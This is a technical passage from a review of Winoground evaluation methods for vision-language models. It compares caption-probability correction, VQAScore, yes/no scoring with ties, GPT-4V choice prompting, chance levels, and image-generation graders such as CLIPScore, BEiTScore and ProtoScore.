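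The correction divides a caption's scores with both photographs by the same number, so it can't change which photograph scores higher for that caption. Accordingly, LLaVA-1.5's image score stayed at 37.0%, while its text score rose from 36.3% to 44.3% and its group score from 24.8% to 27.5%.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction without changing any comparison. The subtraction alters the caption offset but not the matching margin or the image offset. If the correction removed the caption offset completely, every item that passes the image test would also pass the text test, and LLaVA-1.5's group score would be 37.0%. The actual score of 27.5% suggests that a noise image captures only part of the model's preference between two captions.

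The correction helps more on EqBen, where it raised LLaVA-1.5's text score from 25.7% to 42.9%. Many of EqBen's paired images are nearly identical, so caption offsets should matter more.

Lin and colleagues also compared two scores from BLIP, which can write captions and has a separate component for scoring how well a caption matches an image. On Winoground, the matching component had a text score of 35.5% and an image score of 15.8%. The caption probabilities had scores of 27.5% and 21.5%, which is worse for choosing captions but better for choosing images. Full correction raised their text score to 33.7%. Choosing α on half of the items and testing on the other half raised it to 36.6%.

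### The probability of "yes"

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed a simpler method called VQAScore. It turns the caption into a question, such as: does this figure show "there is a mug in some grass"? The similarity score is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

s_ij = P("Yes" | image i, question about caption j)

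With VQAScore, the model doesn't have to assign a probability to the caption, so common wording has no automatic advantage. The model could still be more likely to say yes to a plausible caption, but the results suggest this is a smaller problem. Without any correction, VQAScore gave LLaVA-1.5 a text score of 45.5%, an image score of 41.3% and a group score of 29.8%, all slightly higher than the scores from its corrected caption probabilities.

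Anudeep and Poddar obtained almost the same scores (46.75%, 42.50% and 30.00%) with a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and a differently worded question. They also divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". These details therefore seem to matter little for this model.

LLaVA uses the same image network as CLIP ViT-L/14, but its text score is 18.5 points higher and its image score is 32 points higher. LLaVA chooses images almost as well as it chooses captions, so CLIP's difficulty with choosing images can't come from its image network alone.

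Anudeep and Poddar point out that LLaVA's group score is within two points of the 28.25% that CLIP reaches after mean-erasure. The two scores have different chance levels, though, because mean-erasure raises CLIP's to 25% while LLaVA's remains 16.67%. Rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, LLaVA's score is 16 and CLIP's after mean-erasure is about 4.

Lin and colleagues also trained a model for VQAScore, called CLIP-FlanT5, which scored 60.0% for text, 57.5% for image and 46.0% for group. It has the same image network and training recipe as LLaVA-1.5 but a different language model, FlanT5. LLaVA processes the image before the question, so the question can't affect how it represents the image, whereas in CLIP-FlanT5 the image and the question can influence each other.

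The researchers credit both this design and FlanT5's earlier training on more than 400 language datasets. Replacing the language model changed both at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Written answers and ties

If a program recorded only whether the model writes "yes" or "no", many of the similarity scores would be tied. An item would pass the text test only if the model answered "yes" for both correct pairings and "no" for both wrong ones. The image test would require the same answers, so the text, image and group scores would always be equal. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would score 1/16, or 6.25%, on all three.

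VisProg and ViperGPT, two methods in Lin and colleagues' comparison, have this pattern. Both use a language model to write short programs that call image models. VisProg scored 3.5% on all three measures and ViperGPT scored 7.8%. ViperGPT's score corresponds to 31 items, close to the 25 expected from coin flips. VisProg's score corresponds to 14 items, about what a guesser would get by saying "yes" three quarters of the time. Their text scores very probably fall so far below 25% because of ties.

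Other methods break a caption into several questions and combine the answers. The table compares three of them with the probability methods, all using LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 22.8 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Davidsonian | 21.0 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| VQ2 | 14.0 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| Caption probability | 36.3 | 37.0 | 24.8 |
| Caption probability, corrected | 44.3 | 37.0 | 27.5 |
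| Probability of "yes" (VQAScore) | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |

TIFA's score is the share of questions that the model answers as expected. With only a few questions per caption, the score has few possible values, so ties are likely.

Davidsonian's questions can also fail to distinguish the photographs. One caption describes someone who talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily. The Davidsonian question was whether "the someone" was talking on the phone, and the answer is still "yes" when the angry and happy people swap places. LLaVA-1.5 also answered "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose right answer was "no". Nearly all the items that passed Davidsonian's image test also passed its text test, which is close to the pattern of pure yes-or-no answers.

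Ties probably don't explain VQ2's low text score, because they should also have lowered its image score, which is slightly above chance. VQ2 generates a separate set of questions for each caption, and one set may be easier to satisfy than the other. This would create a caption offset without affecting the image test, which uses the same questions for both photographs.

The bell-curve calculation supports this explanation. If the caption offsets vary twice as much as the margins, and the image offsets vary as much as the margins, a model with no relevant knowledge should score 14.8% on text, 25.0% on image and 10.2% on group. VQ2's results with LLaVA-1.5 are close to all three, and they resemble CLIP's with the roles of images and captions reversed.

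VPEval, which also relies on programs written by a language model, scored 12.8% on text, 11.0% on image and 6.3% on group. Only about half of the examples that passed the text test also passed the group test, so it can't have used pure yes-or-no scores. Ties may still have contributed, but the three totals aren't enough to tell.

### Choosing between options

A third approach is to let the model make the comparison itself. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* tested GPT-4V this way in 2023. For the text score, the researchers showed it one photograph and asked which of two captions, labelled A and B, described the photograph. For the image score, they showed it two photographs and asked which one better matched a caption. Each item therefore required four choices.

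GPT-4V scored 69.25% for text, 46.25% for images and 39.25% for the group score. Asking it to describe the relevant parts of the photographs before choosing raised these scores to 75.25%, 68.75% and 58.75%. The image score rose most, by 22.5 percentage points, or 90 of the 400 items.

One item shows a photograph of a cruise ship with a swimming pool on deck. When asked directly, GPT-4V chose the wrong caption, "a vessel is on and under water". After describing the ship, the pool and the surrounding sea, it chose the right one, "water is on and under a vessel".

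In another test, GPT-4V described the photograph, and GPT-4 chose a caption from the description without seeing the photograph. This gave a text score of 72.25%, or 78.75% when GPT-4 first analysed the two captions. When GPT-4V also chose the caption, the score was only slightly higher, at 80.00%. The descriptions evidently contained most of the information needed. But GPT-4V wrote them to be relevant to the question, so they may already have favoured one of the captions.

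Other researchers asked GPT-4V to rate how well one image matched one caption. Lin and colleagues tested two sets of prompts for this, GPT4V-Eval and VIEScore.

| How researchers questioned GPT-4V | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating for each pairing (VIEScore) | 40.8 | 39.3 | 34.5 |
| A rating for each pairing (GPT4V-Eval) | 44.5 | 49.0 | 36.3 |
| A choice between two options | 69.25 | 46.25 | 39.25 |
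| A description, then a choice | 75.25 | 68.75 | 58.75 |

A model can score lower when it chooses between captions than when it rates them. InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP trained to follow instructions, had a text score of 17.50% when it had to choose, but 44.5% with VQAScore, which uses ratings. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but a gap of 27 points suggests that the choice format was a large part of the problem. We would also expect a score below 25% if InstructBLIP often picked the same caption, or the same letter, for both photographs. Asking for a description first raised its score on the choice test to 31.50%.

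### Different chance levels

These methods have different chance levels because they allow different kinds of guesses.

| What the model sees | What it returns | Text chance (%) | Image chance (%) | Group chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image and one caption | a probability | 25 | 25 | 16.67 |
| One image and one caption | "yes" or "no" | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| One image and two captions, or the reverse | a choice | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
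| Both images and both captions | a one-to-one pairing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The results table for GPT-4V gives 16.67% as the chance level for the group score, but the chance level for four separate choices is 6.25%. Using the correct level, GPT-4V's 58.75% becomes 56 on the corrected scale instead of about 50, which increases its lead over the 34 that SigLIP-B16 gets from joint matching.

Correcting for chance also changes the comparison between GPT-4V and CLIP-FlanT5. GPT-4V's 39.25% without descriptions is lower than CLIP-FlanT5's 46.0%, but both equal 35 on the corrected scale. The correction doesn't make the tasks equally hard, though, because GPT-4V could compare two options directly, while CLIP-FlanT5 judged each pairing alone.

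The same table lists MMICL, a model that received both images and both captions in each prompt. It scored 45.50% on text, 44.99% on image and 43.00% on group. Scores this close would be expected from a model that makes all four comparisons together. If MMICL had to match each caption to a different image, guessing would score 50%, so its higher group score doesn't necessarily mean it did better than GPT-4V, which scored 39.25%.

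*Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) had a model write its reasoning about each image-caption pair, then used GPT-4 to infer the model's answer from the two responses. The score therefore depended partly on GPT-4.

GPT-4.1's group score of 69.75% is easier to compare with earlier results. Zhu and colleagues derived similarity scores from its answer probabilities, following VQAScore, so its chance level is 16.67%. On this kind of test, the best group score rose from CLIP-FlanT5's 46.0% in 2024 to 69.75% in 2025. (GPT-4.1's 91.38% comes from joint matching and doesn't belong in this comparison.)

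Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide answer probabilities when they wrote the paper in September 2025. A model that returns only text can still be tested by asking it to choose between options, but the result isn't directly comparable with one based on probabilities. The 2026 papers with new Winoground results discussed below give no scores for the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so GPT-4.1's result doesn't establish the limit of what current models can do.

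### Grading generated images

Researchers still use dual encoders to grade computer-generated images, even though these models still score below chance on Winoground. A common metric, CLIPScore, is based on the cosine between CLIP's vectors for an image and its text prompt. Choosing the best of several images for one prompt involves the same comparison as Winoground's image test, where CLIP's image offset causes the most errors.

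*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) lists Winoground text, image and group scores of 27.8%, 11.5% and 7.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14. HPSv2, a version of CLIP with extra training on human ratings of generated images, has 11.5%, 7.8% and 4.0%. These figures are identical to those Lin and colleagues published in 2024, so they are probably not new measurements.

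Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, provide newer results. SPECS and PAC-S++ are graders based on CLIP.

| Grader | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECS | 9.3 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| PAC-S++ (ViT-L) | 31.5 | 15.0 | 9.8 |
| BEiTScore, small | 39.5 | 28.5 | 18.3 |
| BEiTScore, large | 55.5 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

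BEiTScore reads an image and its caption together and grades the caption with a single number. Gomes and colleagues started from a model that answers questions about images. They trained it first to tell correct captions from altered ones, including some with swapped roles, changed counts or shuffled words, and then to predict human ratings.

They write that both versions consistently beat chance, but the small version's group score is less than one standard error above chance. The large version is clearly above chance on all three scores. Its group score is about 10 points below VQAScore's, but it has about a seventeenth as many parameters. VQAScore is still in use. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer image grader, includes the probability of "Yes" to VQAScore's original question.

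Training with altered captions raised the large BEiTScore's group score from 27.0% to 34.5% but hardly changed how well its grades agreed with human ratings, probably because those ratings mostly concern short captions and how well the image and caption match overall. A grader can therefore do well on the usual comparison with human ratings and still fail to distinguish who is doing what.

Roy and colleagues directly tested whether graders give higher scores to familiar-looking images. One prompt describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach with the branch as described, and the wrong image shows a cat with the branch wrong. CLIPScore rated the correct image higher in only 25% to 32% of pairs, depending on the subject. Guessing would give 50%, and people chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs.

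This below-chance result points to a consistent preference for the wrong answer, unlike CLIP's low image score on Winoground, because here the more familiar image is always the wrong one.

GPT-5 preferred the correct image in 51% to 56% of pairs. The form of the question may have lowered its score, because it rated each image on a four-point scale and ties counted as failures. A model that chose ratings at random would prefer the correct image in only 37.5% of pairs, so GPT-5 may have been further above chance than it appears.

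Roy and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to give the correct image in such pairs a higher score. The resulting grader, ProtoScore, scored 69.2% for text, 67.4% for images and 64.2% for the group score on Winoground. It has four billion parameters and comes within six points of GPT-4.1, with the same chance level of 16.67%. The paper gives no Winoground score for Qwen3-VL-4B before this training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.
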